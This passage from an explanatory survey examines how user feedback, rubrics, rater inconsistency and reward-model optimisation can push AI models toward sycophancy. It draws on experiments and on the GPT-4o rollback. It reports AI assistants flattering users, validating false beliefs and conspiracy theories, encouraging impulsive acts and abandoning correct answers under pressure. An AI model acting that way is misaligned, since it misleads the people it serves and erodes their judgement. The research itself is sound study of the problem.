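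The team chose hearts partly because they predicted whether people would come back. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but these are still correlations. Hearts and return visits are also both measures of what people do, so hearts could predict return even if people disapprove of the chatbot they return to.

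Users can object only by pressing the thumbs-down button, and to do that they have to notice something wrong and care enough to report it. Someone who has just enjoyed being praised is unlikely to do either.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which several of these methods gave conflicting results for the same model. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company concluded that users in a small trial liked the updated model, based on their thumbs ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI's written principles for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of its checks before launch measured it.

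OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update on 25 April 2025. Three days later it started to withdraw the model, because the update flattered people, encouraged impulsive acts and fuelled anger. OpenAI had already stated its disapproval in writing, and the testers had sensed a problem, but neither the disapproval nor the testers' concern was expressed as a number that could be compared with the trial results.

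It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the problem in combination with other changes that had each looked beneficial. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In remarks quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, since nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

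Measuring time spent and return visits doesn't require users to express an opinion. Nie and colleagues define three such measures for Meta's characters. A user "continues" if she sends another message within ten minutes. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in a test week during which users were active. If the periods are days, a user who opens the app on four of the seven contributes 4/7, or 0.57. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the product at all.

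The team considered these logs too noisy to be the main reward, so it relied on annotators' rankings instead. It used predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. But Meta judged each new model mainly by breadth and depth when testing it on users, so users' behaviour could still influence which model everyone got.

An engagement log can record disapproval only when a user leaves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) gives a mathematical model of people whose impulses and considered judgements conflict, and it calculates the benefit to the user separately from her engagement. She stays away if she expects the platform to do her more harm than good. As long as she expects some net benefit, the log doesn't show whether extra time on the platform is good for her. The paper mentions autoplay as a design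 that suits a platform seeking engagement, because the next video starts without giving the viewer a moment to choose.

Leaving is also ambiguous. The woman might close the app because of the flattery, or because she learned all she needed from reply B.

### Named qualities and written rules

A developer who wants to know whether a reply is flattering can ask annotators directly on the feedback form. Meta's annotators answered set questions about replies as well as ranking them. Throughout the project, they checked whether the character had refused a harmless request and whether it had used a stock phrase, because these were the most common faults. With a similar question about flattery, the woman could choose reply A and mark it as flattering on the same screen. This is the only one of the six methods that can readily record both her susceptibility to flattery and her disapproval of it.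 The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each.

A rater's answer is only useful if she recognises flattery, and the participants in Shi and colleagues' study often took it for normal chatbot behaviour. Raters also have to understand the question in the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Their scores may then differ even if they agree about the reply.

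The author of a rubric decides how replies should be judged before she has a flattering one in front of her. A rubric is therefore the most direct way to record stated disapproval, provided that she foresees how the AI judge will apply her words.

The rubric experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how this can fail. Claude Opus wrote the grading criteria from a prompt that covered each value but did not mention sycophancy. Its supportiveness rubric rewarded replies for validating the user's views and penalised them for challenging those views. Under its social harmony rubric, the judge had to favour replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

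Models trained with rubrics that stressed the chosen values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for models whose rubrics played them down. The rate was 37.89% with a neutral rubric, so about two thirds of the 2.95-point gap came from stressing the values and one third from playing them down. Supportiveness had the largest single effect, at 5.98 points.

The researchers had searched through 3,602 values for those most likely to bias a judge towards sycophancy, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident. In their preliminary tests, safety and educational thoroughness hardly biased the judge.

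### Ratings without a settled preference

A rater may also have no settled view for these methods to record. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two public datasets. On scales up to 100, people scored chatbots' replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers propose asking people again, rewording the question, showing the same two replies in the opposite order, and comparing a person's scores for different items that involve the same value.

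The existing data allowed tests of repetition and wording. Two scores from the same person for near-identical material counted as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms.

For 44 of the inconsistent pairs in PRISM, the prompt, reply and model were identical both times. The researchers judged that 57% of these expressed no preference. For example, one person rated a chatbot's polite answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One rater gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive. These percentages describe a small set of ratings that already conflicted, so they do not show that most feedback expresses no preference.

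In PluriHarms, one person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and an equivalent request in different words at 0. Across prompts with the same meaning, about one in six pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points.

Such errors may not cancel out over many raters the way random errors tend to. The less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Age, politics, personality and the other traits the researchers examined hardly predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen them out in advance.

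Part of the 13-point difference may come from the scale. A strict rater who puts nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has less room to contradict herself than someone who uses the whole scale. The people who passed the test may therefore have been stricter without having clearer views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

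For flattery, such a filter could even keep the wrong people. Suppose that a rater sees the same two replies twice and each time has a probability p of choosing the flattering one, regardless of what she chose before. The probability that her two choices match is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

When shown the same pair of replies twice, a rater who chooses at random makes the same choice half the time. A rater who picks the flattering reply three times out of four makes the same choice 62.5% of the time, and one who always picks it makes the same choice every time. A developer who required 80% consistency would drop the rater who sometimes resists flattery and keep the one who never does. The filter would also keep raters who always pick the candid reply, so its overall effect would depend on which group was larger.

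Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks also miss a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative", because she applies that meaning every time. Even comparing different items can miss a rater who is consistently swayed by flattery, since someone who falls for praise of her bicycle plan may fall just as reliably for praise of her poems.

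## Experiments on what users approve, choose and later regret

Feedback records can't show how people would have reacted to a blunter assistant than the one they used. In an experiment, researchers can control how sycophantic the assistant is, then ask people whether they trusted it, what they decided and whether they would use it again. Several teams have done this since 2025, and researchers at Anthropic have looked for signs of regret among real users. To find a conflict between a person's principles and reactions, a researcher needs both that person's opinion of flattery and their rating of a flattering reply, but nearly all of these studies have only the rating.

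### Advice that takes the user's side

A sycophantic answer about a quarrel can also affect the other person involved. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The Decoder describes one case in which someone asked whether it was all right to have hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

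The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some read about a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, read an AI reply, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. Others discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Each participant saw either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant. Even one exchange with the sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

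A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives detailed results for two of the experiments, in which participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was with the sycophantic assistant.

| | Read about a conflict (804 people) | Discussed their own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
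| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more inclined to return to it with similar questions. These results hardly changed when the researchers accounted for personality and general attitudes to AI.

The same people gave the sycophantic assistant high ratings and let it sway their judgement, but there is no sign that they disapproved of it. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they judged it as objective as the non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies seldom said directly that the user was right. When a user asked about pretending to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model answered that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship beyond money. Someone who hates flattery could fail to notice it in that answer. Dan Jurafsky,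 the study's senior author, thinks users know that models flatter them but don't know that this makes them more self-centred.

In the experiment where people read a reply, the researchers had told the comparison assistant to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The gap in ratings could therefore come from disliking criticism as much as from liking flattery. The results on repair describe what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. For the live conversations, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

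### Choosing between three assistants

A neutral assistant gives a cleaner comparison than a critical one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built one that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. They used a second AI call to remove validating language from GPT-4o's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict once with a sycophantic assistant did not blame the other person more, or see the other side less well, than those who discussed it with the neutral one. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the results suggest that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found arose because the critical assistant made people more conciliatory.

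Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a product in which users can choose an assistant's personality. They asked 500 US adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each participant then briefly discussed it, in random order, with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, labelled only as models A, B and C. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. The result did not depend on the topic or on which assistant came first.

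Participants who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective.

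A developer who treated these choices as judgments of which advice was best would therefore misread many of them. The choices might still be sensible, since someone who has already decided to leave a job may want to talk to an assistant that understands why and have no use for a list of objections. 45.4% of participants preferred one of the other two assistants, so giving everyone the majority's choice would go against the wishes of nearly half.

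Ibrahim and colleagues had separately asked 228 people what kinds of support they would value when discussing a personal situation. Some answered about a person close to them and others about an AI system. Those who answered about an AI placed much less importance on emotional support (by 0.77 standard deviations) and on validation and recognition of their strengths (by 0.64). The two groups placed similar importance on practical advice and on new perspectives.

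The 228 people who answered the question were not the 500 who chose an assistant, so these results don't show that people say they want advice from AI and then choose comfort. Someone could also want less comfort from an AI than from a friend but still want quite a lot of it, or have no objection to an assistant that provides it.

### Candour loses approval, but extra flattery gains little

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a wider range of assistants. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as an objective, a mildly sycophantic or a strongly sycophantic assistant, and left a fourth version unmodified. The objective assistant had to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful, and change its answer only if the user gave a good reason.

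The researchers first tested the assistants without human participants. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistant's answers to factual questions and argued for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective assistant ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the unmodified one. All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test without this pressure, so the instructions changed how readily the assistant gave in rather than how much it knew.

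They then randomly assigned 200 people to one of the assistants to discuss three policy proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated their assistant on five-point scales. The last two columns below show how much higher each assistant's ratings were than the objective assistant's, after statistical adjustment.

| Assistant | Correct after repeated pressure | Respectfulness | Satisfaction |
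|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective assistant about half a point less than the unmodified one. But the two sycophantic assistants scored no higher than the unmodified one on any of these ratings, even though the strongly sycophantic version gave up nearly every correct answer under pressure.

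The unmodified assistant was already fairly sycophantic. When the researchers gave it each side of the same moral conflict separately, it told both sides they were not at fault in 25% of cases, compared with 63% for the strongly sycophantic version and 19% for the objective one. Participants may simply have been comparing the objective assistant with the agreeable ones they were used to.

Naveed and Fain point out that their results do not show people preferring wrong answers. The accuracy scores come from factual questions that participants never saw, and the question of a four-day week has no correct answer. Their instructions also changed tone and agreement together, so the objective assistant may have lost points for how it disagreed, and a warmer assistant that disagreed just as often might not have lost them.

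People's confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 3.6% for the unmodified version. Whether this was good for them depends on whether they had been too confident before. In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails with feedback from one of the assistants. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were no better. The emails were complaints about the wrong pair of headphones and about noisy neighbours, and these tasks may have been too easy for candid feedback to matter.

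Naveed and Fain cite an international survey as evidence that people want accuracy. Respondents named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected from AI. As in the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, one group of people stated the principle and a different group gave the ratings.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, is the main evidence against the idea that users want ever more flattery. In the experiment, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions, such as how to divide $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. Before each decision, they stated which way they were leaning. They made some decisions alone, some after talking for a few minutes with a default chatbot, and some after talking with one that had an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning.

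The added instruction lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and enjoyment by 0.03 points on five-point scales. It also reduced the share of people who wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation, about 65% overall, by 1.5 percentage points, though this difference was of only borderline statistical significance. Participants had some reason to answer honestly, because the researchers acted on the choices of a random 1% of them.

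In decisions without an objectively correct answer, the extra sycophancy still made people surer of their choice. Compared with deciding alone, their confidence rose by 0.19 standard deviations after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot and by 0.12 after talking to the default one. Here the conflict between approval and influence is reversed, since people liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less but it reassured them more.

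The default chatbot also did some good despite being sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning, but it raised enough opposing ones to bring the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share rose to 77% and most of this moderating effect disappeared. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected even the default chatbot to push people further apart.

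These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared a flatterer with a less agreeable adviser, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared one with a neutral and a challenging assistant. In both studies, people preferred the flatterer. The experiments that made an ordinary assistant more flattering found no gain in approval, or a slight loss. As Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, approval may rise with agreeableness only up to about the level of today's assistants. If both replies in a pair were already agreeable, this might also help explain why Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a modest, uneven lean towards validation in public preference data.

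The subject matter differs too. An assistant has little to flatter when someone is choosing a savings account, whereas a person describing a quarrel with her sister has more at stake in being right. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on matters closer to a person's identity. A business plan probably falls in between, since the user can check its figures but may also have spent a year on it.

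### Thumbs-up ratings and regret

In all these experiments, people judged the assistant soon after talking to it, but regret usually takes longer to appear. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for regret in conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The lead author, Mrinank Sharma, also led the 2023 analysis of what predicts raters' choices.

The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations according to three risks. The first is that a conversation might lead the user to believe something false. The second is that the user might hand over a moral judgement, for example by asking Claude whether a partner is abusive and accepting its verdict. The third is that the user might let Claude make a personal decision or write a personal message that doesn't reflect the user's own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false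 beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the team classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They then compared the thumbs-up rate for conversations of this kind with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the researchers found in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
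|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of false beliefs | Above average |
| Moderate or severe risk of handing over moral judgements | Above average |
| Moderate or severe risk of handing over personal decisions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a moral judgement that was not really theirs | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

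The difference between the last three rows seems to depend on whether users recognised that something had gone wrong. The larger sample included about 50 cases in which people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money, but most still held the belief and expressed no regret. In about 50 other cases, users had sent messages drafted or coached by Claude to relatives, former partners or people they were attracted to. Many regretted it immediately. One told Claude that "it wasn't me", and another wished they had trusted their own intuition.

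The low ratings in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, and users who express regret are unlikely to be satisfied. The result shows that a rating can reflect regret that the user feels before leaving the conversation. If the woman with the bicycle plan gives a thumbs-up on Monday and sees her first repair bills in June, her rating will still count in favour of the reply.

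The high ratings are also limited as evidence. A thumbs-up applied to the whole conversation, so the user may have liked something other than the risky part. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply, and people who rate conversations are not typical of all users. However, Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area they examined, so the topic alone is less likely to explain it.

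Their study also did not follow individual users from approval to regret. It compared two sets of conversations, one in which people were satisfied and one in which people had regrets. Users did not have to say in advance whether they wanted an assistant to make such decisions for them, and some might have said yes. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

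### Whether a reward model shares the users' taste

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model favours the kind of reply that users had rated highly. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 generated thousands of conversations that might lead an assistant to validate a dubious claim or take over a user's decision, and the team kept the 360 that most often did so.

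Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360 prompts, and Opus judged which of them risked disempowering the user. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, drawing a number of these replies at random and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. Choosing from 32 replies applies more optimisation pressure than choosing from two. As the number of candidates rose, the share of risky replies among the winners would grow if the reward model tended to score them higher than other replies, and shrink if it tended to score them lower.

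The share of risky replies hardly changed. This is better than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, because a model that simply copied those ratings would presumably have favoured them. But this reward model was trained to favour harmless replies, so developers might hope it would eliminate the risky ones.

The test used artificial prompts and a single company's reward model. Opus was also an unreliable judge. It sometimes reached different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes changed its verdict because of a token phrase such as "but you know best". A small effect in either direction would be hard to detect under those conditions.

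### Following advice without lasting benefit

Acting on advice takes more commitment than rating it thumbs-up, so it might seem a better sign that the advice was good. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of the participants who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice.

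According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, researchers checked back with people two weeks after the conversation, and 60% had followed the advice even on severe, high-stakes problems. But Luettgau and colleagues found no significant long-term improvement in well-being compared with people who had chatted casually.

The finding is a reason not to treat compliance as proof of benefit, but it doesn't show that the advice was bad. One conversation would have to be very good to improve someone's well-being weeks later, and a person can follow advice that makes little difference without regretting it. People are also somewhat critical of the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice from an AI when it came with a poor justification.

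A three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues provides more evidence on whether approval lasts. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant were asked to have twelve conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where people were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical support could do harm.

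Throughout the three weeks, users of the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful than the other two groups did, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. They increasingly felt that the assistant understood them. This experiment gives little reason to expect that users will tire of sycophancy on their own, although Kirk and colleagues had found that people gradually came to like a relationship-seeking chatbot less.

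By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The analysis suggests that satisfaction fell because the assistant had come to seem almost as understanding as the people in their lives. A participant could hardly have noticed such a small change, let alone traced it to the assistant, so it would not have affected her ratings. The measure was exploratory, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

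### One person's principle and rating

The main gap in the evidence is that hardly any study has asked people what they think of flattery and then recorded how the same people rate a flattering reply. The experiments on manipulative farewells have the same gap, because the people who condemned the messages were not the ones who had stayed to answer them.

Combining two separate groups does not solve the problem. Suppose that 45% of people in a survey disapprove of sycophantic assistants, and that 54.6% of another group choose one, as in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Everybody who disapproves might belong to the 45.4% who chose a different assistant, in which case nobody is acting against a principle. Or everybody who disapproves might have chosen the sycophantic one. If a is the share who disapprove and b is the share who choose it, the share who do both can lie anywhere in this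 range:

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1)\ \le\ \text{share who do both}\ \le\ \min(a,\ b)$$

If 80% of people disapproved, at least 34.6% would have to do both. Very widespread disapproval would prove that the conflict exists, provided the two groups were alike. But it would not identify which people were conflicted, so a developer could not check whether they had failed to recognise the flattery or had wanted it anyway.

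A secondary analysis in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* comes closest to a test in the same people. Participants could name the downsides they saw in AI tools, and 456 of the 1,510 named sycophancy. The table compares the decisions of those 456 with everyone else's. The numbers are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that talking to the chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together than deciding alone did.

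| | Named sycophancy as a downside (456 people) | Did not name it (1,054 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Default chatbot | −0.22 | −0.21 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.14 | +0.01 |

The default chatbot influenced people about equally whether or not they had named sycophancy as a concern. Making the chatbot more sycophantic (second row) shifted the result by 0.22 among people who had not named sycophancy, but by only 0.08 among those who had. People who object to sycophancy may be somewhat better at resisting it, but the difference between the groups was borderline and largely disappeared in a simpler version of the analysis. A similar comparison of the 513 people who named flattery found no clear difference for either chatbot.

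This analysis concerns decisions rather than approval, but Conlon and Schwardmann also asked these participants how useful and enjoyable they found each chatbot. Their answers could show whether people who worry about sycophancy rate a sycophantic chatbot lower. Even then, naming sycophancy as a downside of AI is weaker than saying one doesn't want it, because a user might see it only as a risk for other people.

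A direct test would also have to account for the order of the questions. If a researcher asks the woman about flattery just before she reads the replies, she may look for it and choose the critical reply to be consistent. If he asks just afterwards, she may play down her objection to justify having chosen the praise. He could separate the two questions by weeks, or vary their order at random and measure its effect. He would then need to contact her again after she has acted on the advice, which for a bicycle business might mean waiting until the end of its first year.

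## How training enlarges a small bias in the ratings

A developer can't wait a year to see how the bicycle business turns out, so training relies on the clicks already collected. Those clicks may favour flattery only slightly, as when 55 of 100 raters chose reply A, giving it a lead of 0.20 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues worked out how far training can enlarge such a bias, and when it reduces the bias instead.

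### How training reweights replies

An assistant could give many replies to the business plan, each with its own probability. The developer trains it to score highly but penalises it for drifting from the starting model. In theory, this trade-off has an exact solution. Multiply each reply's original probability by a weight, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. The weight is

$$e^{\beta r}$$

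Here r is the reply's score and β is the optimisation pressure, which doubles if the developer halves the penalty for drifting.

Suppose that 30% of the assistant's original replies are flattering and that each scores 0.20 points more than any candid reply. At a pressure of 1, a flattering reply has 1.22 times the weight of a candid one, so flattery's share rises to 36.6 / (36.6 + 70), or 34%. At a pressure of 5, the relative weight is 2.7 and the share is 54%. At 10, the weight is 7.4 and the share is 76%, although raters still prefer a flattering reply to a candid one only 55% of the time.

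The same calculation works for any trait that a reply either has or lacks:

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The share of replies with the trait is originally p, their average weight is m₁, and the average weight of the other replies is m₀. That share grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if m₁ is smaller. If the trait is unrelated to the score, its share stays the same, which is roughly what happened to risky replies in Anthropic's test of its own reward model.

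The result also depends on how often the assistant flattered before training. If only 1% of its original replies were flattering, a pressure of 5 would raise this to 2.7%. An assistant that never flattered would not start, because training in this idealised form can only change the frequency of the kinds of reply the assistant already gives.

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates, has a similar effect. In the example above, a flattering reply wins whenever the candidates include one. With four candidates, that happens 76% of the time. Because this method uses only the order of the scores, the result would be the same even if raters preferred flattery only 51% of the time. But real scores also vary for many other reasons, which would often outweigh such a small lead.

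### When a few strong rejections outweigh mild liking

Raters do not treat all flattery alike. Shapira and colleagues proved that agreeable replies can win most comparisons with candid ones and still have a lower average score, if raters almost unanimously reject a few of the agreeable replies.

Suppose that nine flattering replies in ten beat a candid reply 60% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps one that calls the woman a visionary, wins only 1% of the time. Flattery still wins 54% of all comparisons. But if candid replies score 0, the nine each score 0.405 and the tenth scores −4.595, so the average is

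$$0.9 \times 0.405 - 0.1 \times 4.595 \approx -0.095$$

When training pressure is weak, whether flattery increases or decreases depends only on the average score. Flattery decreases because a few emphatic rejections outweigh frequent mild liking, so condemnation has the most effect under weak pressure. The table shows what happens as the pressure rises, starting from 30% flattery each time.

| Optimisation pressure | All flattering replies win 55% of the time | Nine in ten win 60%, the tenth wins 1% |
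|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30.2% | 29.96% |
| 1 | 34% | 37% |
| 5 | 54% | 75% |
| 10 | 76% | 96% |

The decline never exceeds 0.04 percentage points, and flattery grows again above a pressure of about 0.1. Strong rejection cannot reduce a reply's weight below zero, while the weights of the other nine keep rising. The assistant stops calling people visionaries and gives them more of the milder praise that raters slightly preferred. Even if raters rejected half of all flattering replies this strongly, so that flattery lost most comparisons, its share would fall to 24% at a pressure of 1 but rise to 62% at 5.

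The reward model also has to identify which flattering replies the raters rejected. If it gave all flattering replies the same score, it would match their overall win rate of 54% by scoring them 0.16 points above the replies they were compared with, and training would increase flattery from the start.

In another example, Shapira and colleagues show that a few candid replies with very high scores can reverse the growth of flattery when the pressure is strong. Suppose every flattering reply scores 1 and most candid replies score 0, but one in ten candid replies scores 5 because it is both warm and clear about the repair bill. Flattery rises from 30% to 31% at a pressure of 0.2, then falls to 7% at a pressure of 1. A developer who wants less flattery may therefore gain more from finding candid replies that people love than from collecting more rejections of the worst flattery.

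### Raters who wrote the prompt

How much higher agreeing replies score on average than correcting ones depends on direct comparisons between the two. In the ideal case, the difference equals the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins. A choice between two flattering replies can change which kind of flattery scores higher, but it doesn't show whether raters prefer flattery to candour.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters will favour sycophantic replies more strongly when they also wrote the prompt. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and a person who has just stated a mistaken belief holds it, while someone else may not share it. If so, feedback from users about their own conversations would produce more sycophantic assistants than feedback from independent raters.

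On this account, the woman might choose reply A because she believes her plan is good and takes the praise for an accurate assessment. She would be wrong about the plan, but she would not be going against her dislike of flattery, and no amount of resistance to compliments would change her choice. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge replies to their own prompts, and their ratings lean clearly towards invalid moral claims, which fits the conjecture. But the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared also differed in their prompts, replies and instructions. To test the conjecture properly, researchers would have to show the same pairs of replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers.

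### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes ideal training, with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can give every reply its own score, and a training process that reaches the exact optimum. It also treats agreement as all-or-nothing and considers prompts in which the user's belief is false.

The formula for the average lead also assumes that people's choices can be explained by giving each reply a single score. Shapira and colleagues constructed an example with four replies where this assumption fails. The choices in it favour agreement by 0.32 on the log-odds measure, yet the best-fitting reward model scores agreement 0.07 points lower than correction.

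Real reward models can also favour surface traits. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges, taken together, preferred structured replies 89.5% of the time. For vague or jargon-filled replies, their preferences differed from people's more than half the time. Such traits appeared at different rates in the chosen and rejected replies in the training data, and a reward model can learn to treat them as signs of quality.

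The pressures of 1, 5 and 10 don't correspond to fixed settings in a real system either, because reward models use different scales. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the pressure.

### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such a lead exists in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then compared the average scores.

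Agreeing replies scored higher than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. These models usually gave the right answer the higher score, but in a large minority of cases their scores would still push training towards more agreement.

The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to ordinary replies from a different assistant. As they increased the number of candidates, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This supports the prediction about the direction of the change. But the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the replies, so the test mainly shows that the pattern in its scores carries over from instructed replies to ordinary ones. A version of the assistant trained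 with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than its starting model.

Some of the apparent preference for agreement may be a preference for style. The instruction to support the user probably made the replies more assured and encouraging, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Also, not every prompt contained a mistake; one asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue.

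In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubric experiment, the gap between rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and rubrics that played them down grew during training. It was 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 at the end. AI models did the grading, so the experiment shows how a small difference in reward can accumulate but doesn't measure any bias in human ratings.

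The main evidence against blaming the ratings comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three openly documented models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. It ran three tests on each model, covering giving in to a user's objections, echoing their opinions and protecting their self-image in personal advice.

Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers. For Tülu 3, the score on the personal advice test rose from 47.5% to 74.5% during the imitation stage, then slipped to 73.7% after preference training. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one.

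These results are compatible with the growth formula, in which a trait can shrink and some of it must exist at the start. But they contradict the common claim that most sycophancy comes from preference training. A developer who cleaned up the ratings of these models but kept the same example answers would probably still have a sycophantic assistant.

But human ratings might have contributed earlier. Much of the imitation data came from other companies' advanced models, which had already gone through preference training, so the example answers could contain a bias that raters introduced during that training. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence. Their models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

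### A penalty on agreement

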